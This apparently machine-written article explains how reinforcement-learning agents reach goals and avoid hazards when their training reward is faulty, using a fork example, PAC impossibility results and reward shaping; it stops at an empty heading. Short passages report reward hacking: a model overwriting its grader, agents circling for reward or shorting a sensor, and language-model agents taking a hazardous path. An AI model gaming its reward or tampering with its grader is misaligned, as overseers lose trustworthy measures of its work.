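# Reaching goals and avoiding hazards when a reinforcement-learning agent's reward is perturbed

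## The question, the definitions and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good the result was. Over many attempts, the agent comes to favour the actions that bring the most total reward. Engineers train robots and game-playing programs this way, and developers of large language models use it to improve their models' reasoning.

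A reinforcement-learning agent usually has only its reward to learn from. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock without hitting a worker. The designer has to express this goal as a numerical reward, and the sensors, people or software that supply the reward at each training step often get it wrong. The question is whether an agent trained on these faulty rewards will still reach the dock without hitting the worker.

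### How an agent learns from reward

The standard model of the agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so earlier events matter only if the state records them.

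A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, either a fixed choice or a set of probabilities. An episode is one run of a policy from a starting state until the task ends, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Most work discounts later rewards by multiplying by γ, a number below 1, once for each step after the first, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 counts as 1 at the first step, 0.95 at the second and about 0.63 at the tenth.

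The return varies by chance from one episode to the next, so researchers compare policies by expected return, which they call a policy's value. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Every finite discounted MDP has at least one optimal policy that never randomises. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. When the gap is small, a small error can change which action the agent chooses.

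At the start the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards. In Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, it keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action and corrects that estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions b available there, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The agent must also explore, meaning that it sometimes takes an action it does not currently rate highest. An error in r enters the estimate for the action just taken, then spreads through the maximum to the estimates for preceding states.

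### Goals, hazards and two probabilities

The goal set contains the states the agent should reach, and the hazard set contains the states it should avoid. In a reach-avoid task, the agent has to reach the goal set without first entering the hazard set. In *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) define two probabilities for each policy. The goal probability is the chance that an episode reaches the goal before any hazard. The hazard probability is the chance that it ever enters a hazard. They look for the policy with the highest goal probability among those that keep the hazard probability under a chosen limit. Both probabilities are needed because they don't have to add up to 1. For example, both are 0 for an agent that never moves.

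Researchers commonly assume that a hazard is final. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026), an agent can never leave an unsafe state, which suits failures such as a robot's collision. Omidi and colleagues also treat the goal as final.

When the hazard probability is limited, a policy that makes one random choice at the start can do better than any unchanging rule. In a three-state case from Omidi and colleagues, the agent may wait or attempt a move. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, and a fixed share of successful moves end in the hazard. Suppose that share is 0.1 and the hazard limit is 0.09. An agent with an unchanging rule that attempts the move even rarely ends up in the hazard with probability 0.1, which breaks the limit. The only unchanging rule within the limit is to wait forever, which gives a goal probability of 0. If the agent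 instead makes one random choice at the start, with a 0.9 probability of committing to attempt the move and a 0.1 probability of committing to wait, its hazard probability is 0.09, within the limit, and its goal probability is 0.81.

Neither probability is the same as a value. In *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, Hoshino and Nakahira (2026) prove that the value can equal the goal probability if the reward is suitable and undiscounted and the state includes the time remaining. Designers more often combine goal and hazard into a single return, and Pan and colleagues object that this makes the value harder to interpret.

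### True reward and training reward

The true reward expresses what the designer intends, and the training reward is what the agent learns from. A reward perturbation is any difference between the two, whatever its cause. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add this difference to the MDP as a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. In one of their examples, an agent in a boat-racing game circles a small lagoon and repeatedly hits the same targets. Its observed reward is high, but it loses every race. Everitt and colleagues therefore measure failure as regret in true reward, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than an agent that knew the real situation.

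The two rewards can also diverge when there is a hazard. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, placed language models in small grid worlds that track both an observed reward and a hidden score for safe performance. In one of these worlds, the shorter path runs through a hazardous region, and a supervisor is present only some of the time. All four models they tried preferred the shorter path whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 in observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. The prompts explained neither the aim nor the reward, so these figures are little evidence about deliberate exploitation. The training runs are more informative, because the gap widened when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the observed reward.

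*Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021) is an early study of perturbed goal rewards. Its agent moves on a 20×20 grid with obstacles and receives a reward only when it reaches a goal state. The experimenters disturb that reward with varying probability. Nothing else marks the goal in such a task, so the agent has no other signal to check the reward against.

### The running example: a short route and a long route

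An agent at a fork chooses once between waiting, a short route and a long route. If it waits, it stays at the fork for the rest of the episode and receives no reward. The short route takes it to the goal with probability 0.9 and to the hazard with probability 0.1, arriving at step 2 in both cases. The long route always reaches the goal, at step 6. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −C for entering the hazard, where C is the size of the penalty. Either outcome ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.95, and a reward received at step k is multiplied by γ^(k−1).

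The long route is then worth 0.95^5, or about 0.774. The short route is worth 0.95 × (0.9 − 0.1C).

| Choice | Goal probability | Hazard probability | Value at C = 1 | Value at C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Long route | 1 | 0 | 0.774 | 0.774 |

The long route is much better on both probabilities. It also has the higher value at both penalties, but the action gap is only 0.014 at C = 1, because discounting lowers the long route's value for its four extra steps. At C = 5 the gap is 0.394.

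### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

Suppose the true penalty is 5, but a fault changes it to 1 in the training reward. Whether the agent is still safe depends on which agent we mean.

A guarantee on the optimum concerns the policy that exactly maximises the training reward, regardless of how that policy is found. At the fork, the long route is best whether the penalty is 1 or 5, so a policy that exactly maximises the faulty reward takes that route and never meets the hazard.

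A guarantee on the learned policy concerns what an algorithm produces after training. Some guarantees hold only in the limit. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, prove that Q-learning with suitably corrected rewards converges to the optimal action values with probability 1 if training continues forever and the step sizes shrink at the right rate. Others hold after a stated number of samples and guarantee that, with high probability, the learned policy's value is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. Chi and colleagues define the aim of policy learning using such a tolerance.

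For the fork, the difference between the optimum and the learned policy is large. Suppose the agent estimates each route's value by averaging the returns it has seen. The long route always gives the same return, so only the short route's estimate is uncertain. With the correct penalty of 5, the agent needs about 19 tries of the short route to reduce the chance of wrongly ranking it first to roughly one in seven. The faulty penalty of 1 leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent then needs about 1,700 tries, some ninety times as many, to reduce that chance to one in six.

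Those 1,700 tries are real trips down the short route, and about 170 of them end in the hazard. A guarantee on behaviour during training would have to limit that number, and neither of the other two guarantees does. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) illustrates the difference with a perfect reward, in a grid world where the agent can fall off a cliff. With an exploration rate of 0.3, Q-learning settles on the path right above the cliff. This path is best once the random moves stop, but the agent falls while they continue. SARSA, a related algorithm, keeps a safe distance because it learns the value of the actions the agent takes, including random ones. At the fork, an agent that already prefers the long route but picks one of the three actions at random in 30% of episodes takes the short route in 10% of episodes. It therefore enters the hazard about ten times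 per thousand episodes.

### Why a bound on lost return is not a bound on hazards

The theorems of Wang and colleagues and the tolerance in Chi and colleagues concern value (return). So does an older bound by Singh and Yee, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates. If the estimated values of states are wrong by at most ε, an agent that acts on them loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in value. For γ = 0.95 that is 38ε. Such bounds can rule out disastrous losses of return, but converting them into how often the agent enters a hazard requires facts about the task.

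This can be calculated exactly for the fork. Suppose an algorithm guarantees that its policy loses at most 0.01 in true value. The policy may mix the two routes, and its loss is the action gap multiplied by the probability of taking the short route. At C = 1 the gap is 0.014, so the policy can take the short route up to 73% of the time, which gives a hazard probability of up to 0.073. At C = 5 the same guarantee limits the short route to 2.5% of the time and the hazard probability to 0.0025. Raising C from 1 to 5 therefore reduces the permitted hazard probability by a factor of nearly thirty.

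The loss in value does not determine the goal probability either. A policy that uses its whole allowance on waiting never enters the hazard but misses the goal in about 1.3% of episodes. A large loss can also be harmless. An agent that idled on the long route and arrived at step 10 would lose 0.14 in value, ten times what it loses by taking the short route at C = 1, but its goal probability would be 1 and its hazard probability 0.

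Some researchers avoid the conversion by defining risk differently. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) defines risk by the existence of unsafe states that the agent should avoid, rather than by the variance of the return or its worst case. That definition matches the hazard probability. Most results on perturbed rewards do not use it, and for those results the action gap and the penalty must be obtained from another source.

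### Where perturbed rewards come from

Sensors are the most obvious source of perturbed rewards. Wang and colleagues mention robots whose readings drift with temperature and lighting, and Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. People who supply rewards disagree with one another and with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports estimates of the share of wrong labels that range from under 4% in the HelpSteer dataset to about 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict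 such labels and use its output as the reward, but this network tends to memorise the errors along with the preferences. Automatic checkers, which compare an answer with a key or run a program against tests, also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were all mathematically identical to the key. The agent may also be able to alter its own reward. In a case from the same survey, the language model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded it, and by the end of training it was exploiting that access in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the tasks.

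## Writing a goal and a hazard as a reward

A reward can favour the wrong route even when the agent receives exactly the numbers the designer wrote. At the fork, the safer long route has the higher discounted return only if 0.95^5 > 0.95 × (0.9 − 0.1C), which requires the penalty C to exceed about 0.855. If the designer sets C to 0.8, an agent that maximises this reward perfectly takes the short route and enters the hazard in 10% of episodes.

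Discounting creates this danger. Without it, the long route is worth 1 and the short route 0.9 − 0.1C, so the long route is best for every C ≥ 0, even with no penalty. With γ = 0.95, the four extra steps reduce the long route's value by about 19%, which outweighs the short route's 10% chance of missing the goal. A discount factor above about 0.974 would solve the problem at this fork, but a longer detour would need a higher one. With γ = 0.95 and C = 1, one more step would reduce the long route's value to 0.735, below the short route's 0.76.

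Penalizing every step slightly, as designers sometimes do instead of discounting, has the same effect. If the penalty at the fork is 0.1 per step, the long route is best only when C exceeds 3. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give an extreme example with a chain of four states, where each step carries a penalty of 1 and the hazard is closer to the start than the goal is. If the penalty for entering the hazard is also only 1, the best policy is to enter it, because that ends the episode sooner. If the hazard penalty exceeds 2, the best policy always reaches the goal.

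### No discounted reward works in every environment

A designer in reinforcement learning usually knows the states, the actions and which states are goals, but not the transition probabilities. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for some sets of states and actions, no single choice of rewards and discount factor works for all transition probabilities. Whatever the choice, there are transition probabilities under which a policy that is optimal for the reward doesn't maximize the probability of reaching a goal. This is true even if the reward may depend on the whole history of the episode.

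The counterexample has four states. From the start state, the first action leads to the goal with probability p₁ and otherwise to a dead end. The second action leads to a waiting state, where the agent stays with probability p₃ at each step and otherwise moves to the goal.

When p₁ and p₃ are both 1, the first action always reaches the goal and the second never does, so the reward has to give the first action a higher return by some margin ε. Because of discounting, all rewards after some step t are together worth less than half of ε. If p₃ is lowered to just below 1, the agent very probably still spends the first t steps in the waiting state. The second action's return hardly changes, but the action now eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. If p₁ is also lowered to just below 1, the first action sometimes fails. The second action is then the right one, but the first still has the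 higher return. Alur and colleagues add that a similar proof covers avoiding a hazard.

The penalty required in the fork can vary widely. If the long route is replaced with a single state that the agent leaves for the goal with probability q at each step, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 for any q above 0. At q = 0.2 it arrives at step 6 on average, and any penalty above 0.67 makes this route best. At q = 0.01 the penalty has to exceed 7.3. A penalty of 9 would be enough for every q above 0, because the short route would then be worth nothing, but a short route with a 1% hazard would need a penalty of 99. Raising the discount factor γ has the same weakness. Alur and colleagues review methods that preserve the best policy once γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

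A weaker guarantee holds for all transition probabilities. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) defines one policy as dominating another if, by every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have met the hazard, and is strictly better on one of these at some time step. A reward is guaranteed to produce a policy that no other policy dominates if the return from staying in ordinary states forever lies between the hazard's reward and the goal's. Ranking the three kinds of state in the right order is not enough. In a standard grid world, 90.5% of 1,000 random rewards that ranked lava below ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal produced dominated policies.

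The fork meets the condition for every C above 0, yet at C = 0.5 the agent takes the short route. Neither route dominates the other, because the short one reaches the goal sooner but is less safe. The condition therefore rules out pointless behaviour but doesn't determine whether the agent chooses speed or safety.

The limit-average reward, which is the mean reward per step over an endless run, avoids the problem. Alur and colleagues give a reward of 1 for every step after the agent has reached the goal and 0 before that. The average is then 1 for a run that reaches the goal, however late, and 0 for any other run, so the expected average equals the probability of reaching the goal. For hazards, they give 1 per step until the agent enters one and 0 from then on. If the goal and hazard are final, the expected average of the goal reward is 1 on the long route, whatever its length, 0.9 on the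 short route and 0 for waiting.

The same approach extends to any task that a designer can state in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time such as "eventually reach the dock" or "never hit a worker". *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that this works for rewards that depend on a finite memory of the episode, and that rewards without memory are not always enough.

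### How much experience a guarantee needs

These results concern the optimum. A guarantee for the learned policy is called probably approximately correct (PAC) if it holds with high probability after a stated number of samples. That number may depend on the tolerance and failure probability, which the user chooses, and on the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which are unknown in advance.

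PAC algorithms exist for discounted return, but Alur and colleagues prove that none exists for avoiding a hazard forever, and they note that a modified proof covers reaching a goal. Their proof uses two environments, in which the agent can stay where it starts or move to a second place and stay there. In each environment, one place is safe and the other leads to the hazard with a tiny probability at each step. The environments differ in which place is safe. An agent that stays in the unsafe place forever enters the hazard with probability 1, so a good policy for one environment is a bad policy for the other. For any limit on the number of samples, the probability per step can be so small that the agent probably never enters the hazard within that limit, and then it can't tell which environment it is in.

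Discounted return is easier to learn because it gives little weight to a small chance of entering the hazard at each step. Suppose this chance is 0.001 for as long as the agent stays where it is, and the penalty is 1. If the agent stays forever, it eventually enters the hazard with probability 1, but with γ = 0.95 the expected discounted penalty is only about 0.02. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.02 in value therefore has no reason to leave.

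This also rules out approximate translations. Alur and colleagues call a translation robust if, for any tolerance on the probability of staying safe, every policy with return close enough to optimal meets that tolerance. They prove that no robust translation to discounted reward exists. The result holds even if the designer trains in a modified environment with extra states, provided each simulated step uses at most one step of the real environment. They left open whether allowing unlimited real steps per simulated step would help.

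Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, identify exactly which tasks in linear temporal logic have PAC guarantees. A task has such a guarantee if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has succeeded. "Reach the dock within 100 steps" and "hit nobody for 100 steps" meet this condition, but "eventually reach the dock" and "never hit anybody" don't.

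Yang and colleagues also calculate the minimum number of samples an agent needs. In their simplest example, one action leads to the goal with probability p at each step, the other leads to a dead end with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. Until the agent has seen one of these transitions, it can only guess which action is right. To keep its probability of failure to 0.1, it needs at least about 1,600 samples if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on this example, the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) proves a similar lower bound, under which the samples needed for some state and action grow at least in proportion to 1/p.

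In a later paper, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Yang, Littman and Carbin give a general condition sufficient for learning. For any tolerance, there must be a number of steps such that any two runs that agree for that many steps have scores within that tolerance of each other. Discounted return meets this condition, but eventual success doesn't, because two runs can agree for any number of steps before one succeeds and the other fails.

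The difficulty remains after training, when someone only wants to check the policy. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) study a certificate that a fixed policy reaches its goal with probability 1. The certificate gives each state a non-negative number that must fall, on average, by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the goal. They prove that no method can find or check such a certificate using a number of samples fixed in advance from the environment's size and the desired confidence. Finding one is possible with a known lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities.

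### Learning without knowing the rarest transition

Knowing the smallest transition probability also makes PAC learning possible. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use it to calculate a time limit long enough for a run to show its permanent behaviour. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.1, their formula gives a limit of about 600 billion steps.

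The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) guesses the smallest transition probability instead. At stage k, it assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2^k, and it sets both its tolerance and its failure probability to 1/2^k. It then runs enough simulations to estimate the transition probabilities, calculates lower and upper limits on the probability of reaching the goal, and chooses a policy.

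At some stage the guess falls below the true smallest probability, and from then on each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. Later the tolerance also falls below the difference between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within the tolerance must be optimal. The difference is above 0 because the algorithm considers only the finitely many policies that make one fixed choice in each state. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and every stage after some point produces a policy with the highest possible goal probability.

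Nobody knows in advance at which stage the guarantee takes full effect. At the fork, it does so at stage 4, because the smallest transition probability is 0.1 and the two best goal probabilities also differ by 0.1. Someone who knew only that the fork has nine states, three actions and probabilities in tenths would have to use Palasamudram and colleagues' general lower bound on that difference, and could count on an optimal policy only from stage 252.

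In their experiments, the policies improved much faster than that limit suggests, reaching their final goal probability at a median of stage 2 on nine standard benchmarks. But in one benchmark the upper and lower limits began to converge only around stage 16, so the agent had an optimal policy long before the calculations could confirm that it was optimal.

Their method stores an estimate for every possible transition, whereas Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, store only one value for each state and action. They run ordinary Q-learning without a discount factor and fix the values at 1 in the goal and 0 in every other final state. They prove that the estimates converge to the maximum probabilities of reaching the goal, provided the agent can't stay in non-final states forever.

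That condition matters because discounting also has the benefit of discouraging delay. Suppose the agent at the fork could wait for one step and then choose again. Without discounting, waiting would be worth as much as leaving, since the long route would still be available. An agent that broke the tie in favour of waiting would wait at every step and never reach the goal. The usual remedy is to merge each set of states in which the agent could stay forever into a single state.

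Both methods maximise the goal probability alone. If the goal and hazard are final, the hazard probability can't exceed 1 minus the goal probability. This guarantees a low hazard probability only when the best policy nearly always reaches the goal.

### A deadline makes the reward exact

With a deadline, the outcome is decided within a fixed number of steps, and the reward can be simple. Hoshino and Nakahira add a countdown to the state and make the target and the hazard final, so the agent cannot leave either once it enters. The agent receives 1 if it is in the target when the countdown ends, and 0 otherwise. A policy's undiscounted value therefore equals its goal probability, so a policy that loses 0.01 in value loses exactly 0.01 in goal probability.

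The agent needs the countdown because the best action can depend on the time left. If the agent is at the fork with six steps left, the long route reaches the goal with probability 1. With five steps left, the long route takes too long, so the best choice is the short route, which reaches the goal with probability 0.9.

In this last case, missing the deadline and entering the hazard both earn 0, so with five steps left the agent accepts a 10% chance of entering the hazard when it could have waited safely. A designer who thinks entering the hazard is worse than missing the deadline has to add a penalty for entering it.

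### From lost return to the two probabilities

When the hazard carries a penalty, a policy's value is no longer a probability, but simple algebra still gives limits on the probabilities of ending in the goal and in the hazard. Suppose an episode gives a reward of +1 if it ends in the goal, −C if it ends in the hazard and 0 otherwise, without discounting. A policy that ends in the goal with probability G and in the hazard with probability H then has value G − CH.

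Suppose some policy has goal probability 1 − η and hazard probability h, so that its value is 1 − η − Ch. If the learned policy loses at most δ against it, then

G − CH ≥ 1 − η − Ch − δ

An episode can't end in both the goal and the hazard, so G is at most 1 − H. Putting 1 − H in place of G and rearranging gives

H ≤ (η + Ch + δ) / (1 + C)

Since H can't be negative, the first inequality also gives

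G ≥ 1 − η − Ch − δ

The loss δ has to be measured in true, undiscounted return. It may come from too little training, errors in the reward, or both.

At the fork, the long route has η = 0 and h = 0, so a loss of at most 0.01 in undiscounted return keeps the hazard probability below 0.005 at C = 1 and below about 0.0017 at C = 5. The goal probability is at least 0.99 in both cases. The same loss in discounted return allowed a hazard probability of up to 0.073 at C = 1. Removing the discount therefore makes the limit almost fifteen times tighter without changing the penalty or the agent's accuracy.

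### Choosing the penalty

When a hazard-free route exists, a larger C tightens the limit on the hazard and costs nothing in the limit on the goal. The choice is harder when every useful route carries some risk. Suppose the best route reaches the goal with probability 0.99 and enters the hazard with probability 0.01, and the agent can also wait. For a loss of at most 0.01, the two formulas give these limits:

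| Penalty C | Value of the best route | Hazard probability at most | Goal probability at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.011 | 0.89 |
| 49 | 0.50 | 0.0102 | 0.49 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.0101 | no guarantee |

Raising C from 1 to 99 lowers the limit on the hazard by only a third and removes the guarantee on the goal. The penalty itself causes this, so a better proof would not change it. At C = 49, the agent would give up the 99% route for one that never meets the hazard but reaches the goal only 51% of the time. Once C exceeds 99, the 99% route has negative value and the best policy is to wait forever. In general, waiting is better than taking a route when C is greater than the route's goal probability divided by its hazard probability. For the fork's short route, that threshold is C = 9.

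C therefore works as an exchange rate. At C = 49, the agent accepts one more percentage point of hazard probability only if it gains more than 49 percentage points of goal probability. A designer who can't choose such a rate may prefer to limit the hazard probability with a separate constraint.

Researchers have also proposed formulas for a penalty large enough to keep the agent safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as permanent and subtracts a penalty C at every step spent there. It assumes that an unsafe action leads to such a state within a known number of steps, H. For every safe action to be better than every unsafe one, the penalty must outweigh all the reward the agent could collect on the way. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, C must exceed 1/γ^H − 1. At γ = 0.95, that is about 0.67 for H = 10, 12 for H = 50 and 168 for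 H = 100. The required penalty grows with H because discounting shrinks penalties that arrive later.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues cover hazards that occur by chance, using undiscounted return. Their penalty is the range of the ordinary rewards, multiplied by the longest expected time to finish and divided by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For the fork this gives 1 × 6 / 0.1, or 60, although any C ≥ 0 is enough there without discounting. The penalty is this large because it must work for every task reward within the range. They also assume that a policy that never finishes has a value of minus infinity, which excludes an agent that can wait without losing reward. If the short route were the only way to the goal and the agent could wait without losing reward, a penalty of 60 would keep it at the fork forever.

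Their formula needs facts about the environment that an agent rarely has, so they let the agent estimate the penalty during training from the lowest and highest rewards and values it has seen so far. This makes the penalty sensitive to faulty rewards, because the lowest reward seen can only go down. A single false reading of −1,000 would keep the penalty at 1,000 or more for the rest of training.

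Large penalties also slow learning, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues found when they varied the penalty for entering lava in a small grid world from 0 to 5. Many algorithms have an error proportional to the range of the rewards, which is 1 + C here. If δ grows in that proportion, its contribution to the limit on the hazard, δ/(1 + C), stays the same however large the penalty is, and the agent needs more samples to reduce it.

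## Which reward errors change the learned behaviour, and how large they must be

A reward error does harm only if it changes what the agent does. Some very large errors leave the best policy unchanged, while some tiny ones make the agent switch from a safe route to an unsafe one. So the size of an error doesn't determine the loss δ, which the limits on the goal and hazard probabilities depend on.

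### Scaling and shaping

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A sensor that reports every reward at a tenth of its true size leaves the long route best at the fork. It also shrinks the action gap to a tenth of its size, so any other error that isn't scaled down becomes ten times as large relative to the gap. Scaling only some of the rewards is riskier because it changes the size of the penalty C relative to the goal reward.

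Designers often use reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise receive nothing until it reached the goal. The added rewards can change which behaviour earns the most. Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent on a bicycle that loses 1 point at every step and earns 100 at the goal. Suppose it also earns 3 points for each step towards the goal, with no matching penalty for a step away. One step forward and one back then earn 1 point in total, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent trained with the same mistake learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

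Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward. Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

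The sum telescopes because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does, and the discounted last potential. If the episode never ends, discounting shrinks the last potential to 0. If it does end, the designer has to set the potential of the last state to 0. Every policy's return from s₀ then changes by −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies and the differences between their returns stay the same. The action gaps don't change either, because every action value in a state s falls by Φ(s).

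Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is certain to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows something about the transition probabilities or the original reward.

Shaping can change which behaviour is best if the last state's potential is not 0. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should prefer the second, but with shaping it prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99. At the fork with C = 1, a potential of 0.2 at the goal and 0 everywhere else is enough to make the short route best, because it adds about 0.162 to that route's value but only 0.147 to the long route's, which arrives later. Grześ's remedy is to use a potential of 0 for whatever state an episode stops in, even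 if only a time limit stopped it there.

### A constant added to every step

A sensor with a fixed offset adds the same amount c to every reward. In a task that never ends, this raises every policy's return by c/(1 − γ) and changes nothing else. If the task can end, the agent receives c only until it does, so a positive c rewards the agent for prolonging the episode.

At the fork, an agent that waits forever collects 20c. On the long route it collects c for six steps, worth about 5.3c after discounting, plus 0.774 for the goal. Waiting becomes the best choice once c exceeds about 0.053, and the probability of reaching the goal falls from 1 to 0. This threshold equals (1 − γ)/γ regardless of the route's length or the penalty, because an agent one step from the goal gains 1 by finishing but gives up all the later constants, which are worth cγ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an offset of about 0.010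 is enough to keep the agent from finishing.

Adding a negative constant to the reward penalises each step, so it favours the short route. At C = 5, the short route becomes best once the constant is below about −0.118. At C = 1, the threshold is about −0.0041, and crossing it raises the hazard probability from 0 to 0.1.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the requirement that the potential be 0 at final states. Adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) everywhere, including the final states. For c = 0.1 this potential is −2. Correct shaping would add 0.1 at ordinary steps and 2 at the last one, to make up for the constants the agent will no longer collect. Every policy would then gain exactly 2, and the long route would be best again.

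This correction preserves the best policy, but it can still mislead an agent that is learning. The extra 2 also applies to the step into the hazard, so with C = 1 the reward for that step is +1. Müller and Kudenko warn that large shaping rewards at the end of episodes can lead an exploring agent to seek out any final state or to avoid all of them.

Reward shaping can change how quickly an agent learns even when the best policy stays the same. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a 25×25 grid, and the shaping reward used the optimal value of each state as its potential. When the agent's action values started at 0.01, it learned the route quickly. When they started at 0, it also improved quickly but took much longer to settle. When they started at 1 or −1, it hadn't converged after 100,000 steps. The shaping theorem therefore guarantees that the best policy is preserved, but the number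 of hazards an agent enters during training can still change.

### Harmless in one environment only

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every reward change that preserves the best actions when the transition probabilities are fixed. A new reward R₂ has the same best actions as the old one if there is a function Ψ such that, for every state s and action a,

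expected value of [R₂ + γΨ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were best before and for no others. Ψ is then the optimal value under the new reward. The condition allows very large changes, because the reward for an inferior action can fall without limit, or rise until the action is almost as good as the best one. Replacing the fork's penalty of 5 with 1 is such a change, although it makes one reward wrong by 4.

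Some of these changes are harmless only if the agent finds the best policy. Suppose the true penalty is 10 and the training penalty is 5. The long route is best under both. With the true penalty, the short route is worth −0.095 and waiting is second best, but with the training penalty the short route is second best. An agent that never discovers the long route then takes the short one and enters the hazard in 10% of episodes, when it should have waited. Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the whole ranking of policies because practical algorithms may miss the best one. Positive scaling and potential-based shaping preserve this ranking.

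Other changes are harmless only while the environment stays the same. When a reward depends on the next state, it affects the agent's action values only through its average over the possible next states. At C = 5, the last step of the short route pays 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. Paying 0.444 for reaching the goal by this route and 0 for entering the hazard gives the same average. An agent trained on this reward still takes the long route, even though entering the hazard is no longer penalised.

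Now suppose the long route closes and the short route's hazard probability rises to 0.5. The short route's true value is then −1.9, so the agent should wait. Under the altered reward, its value is 0.21, and an agent retrained on this reward enters the hazard in half of its episodes. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward that gives the right action values in the first can have any average in the second.

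When outcomes are random, knowing which of two runs is better, but not by how much, isn't enough to determine the best behaviour. For example, with a hazard penalty of either 0.5 or 5, reaching the goal is better than waiting, and waiting is better than hitting the hazard. But the short route is best when the penalty is 0.5, and the long route is best when it is 5.

### Limits for an error of a given size

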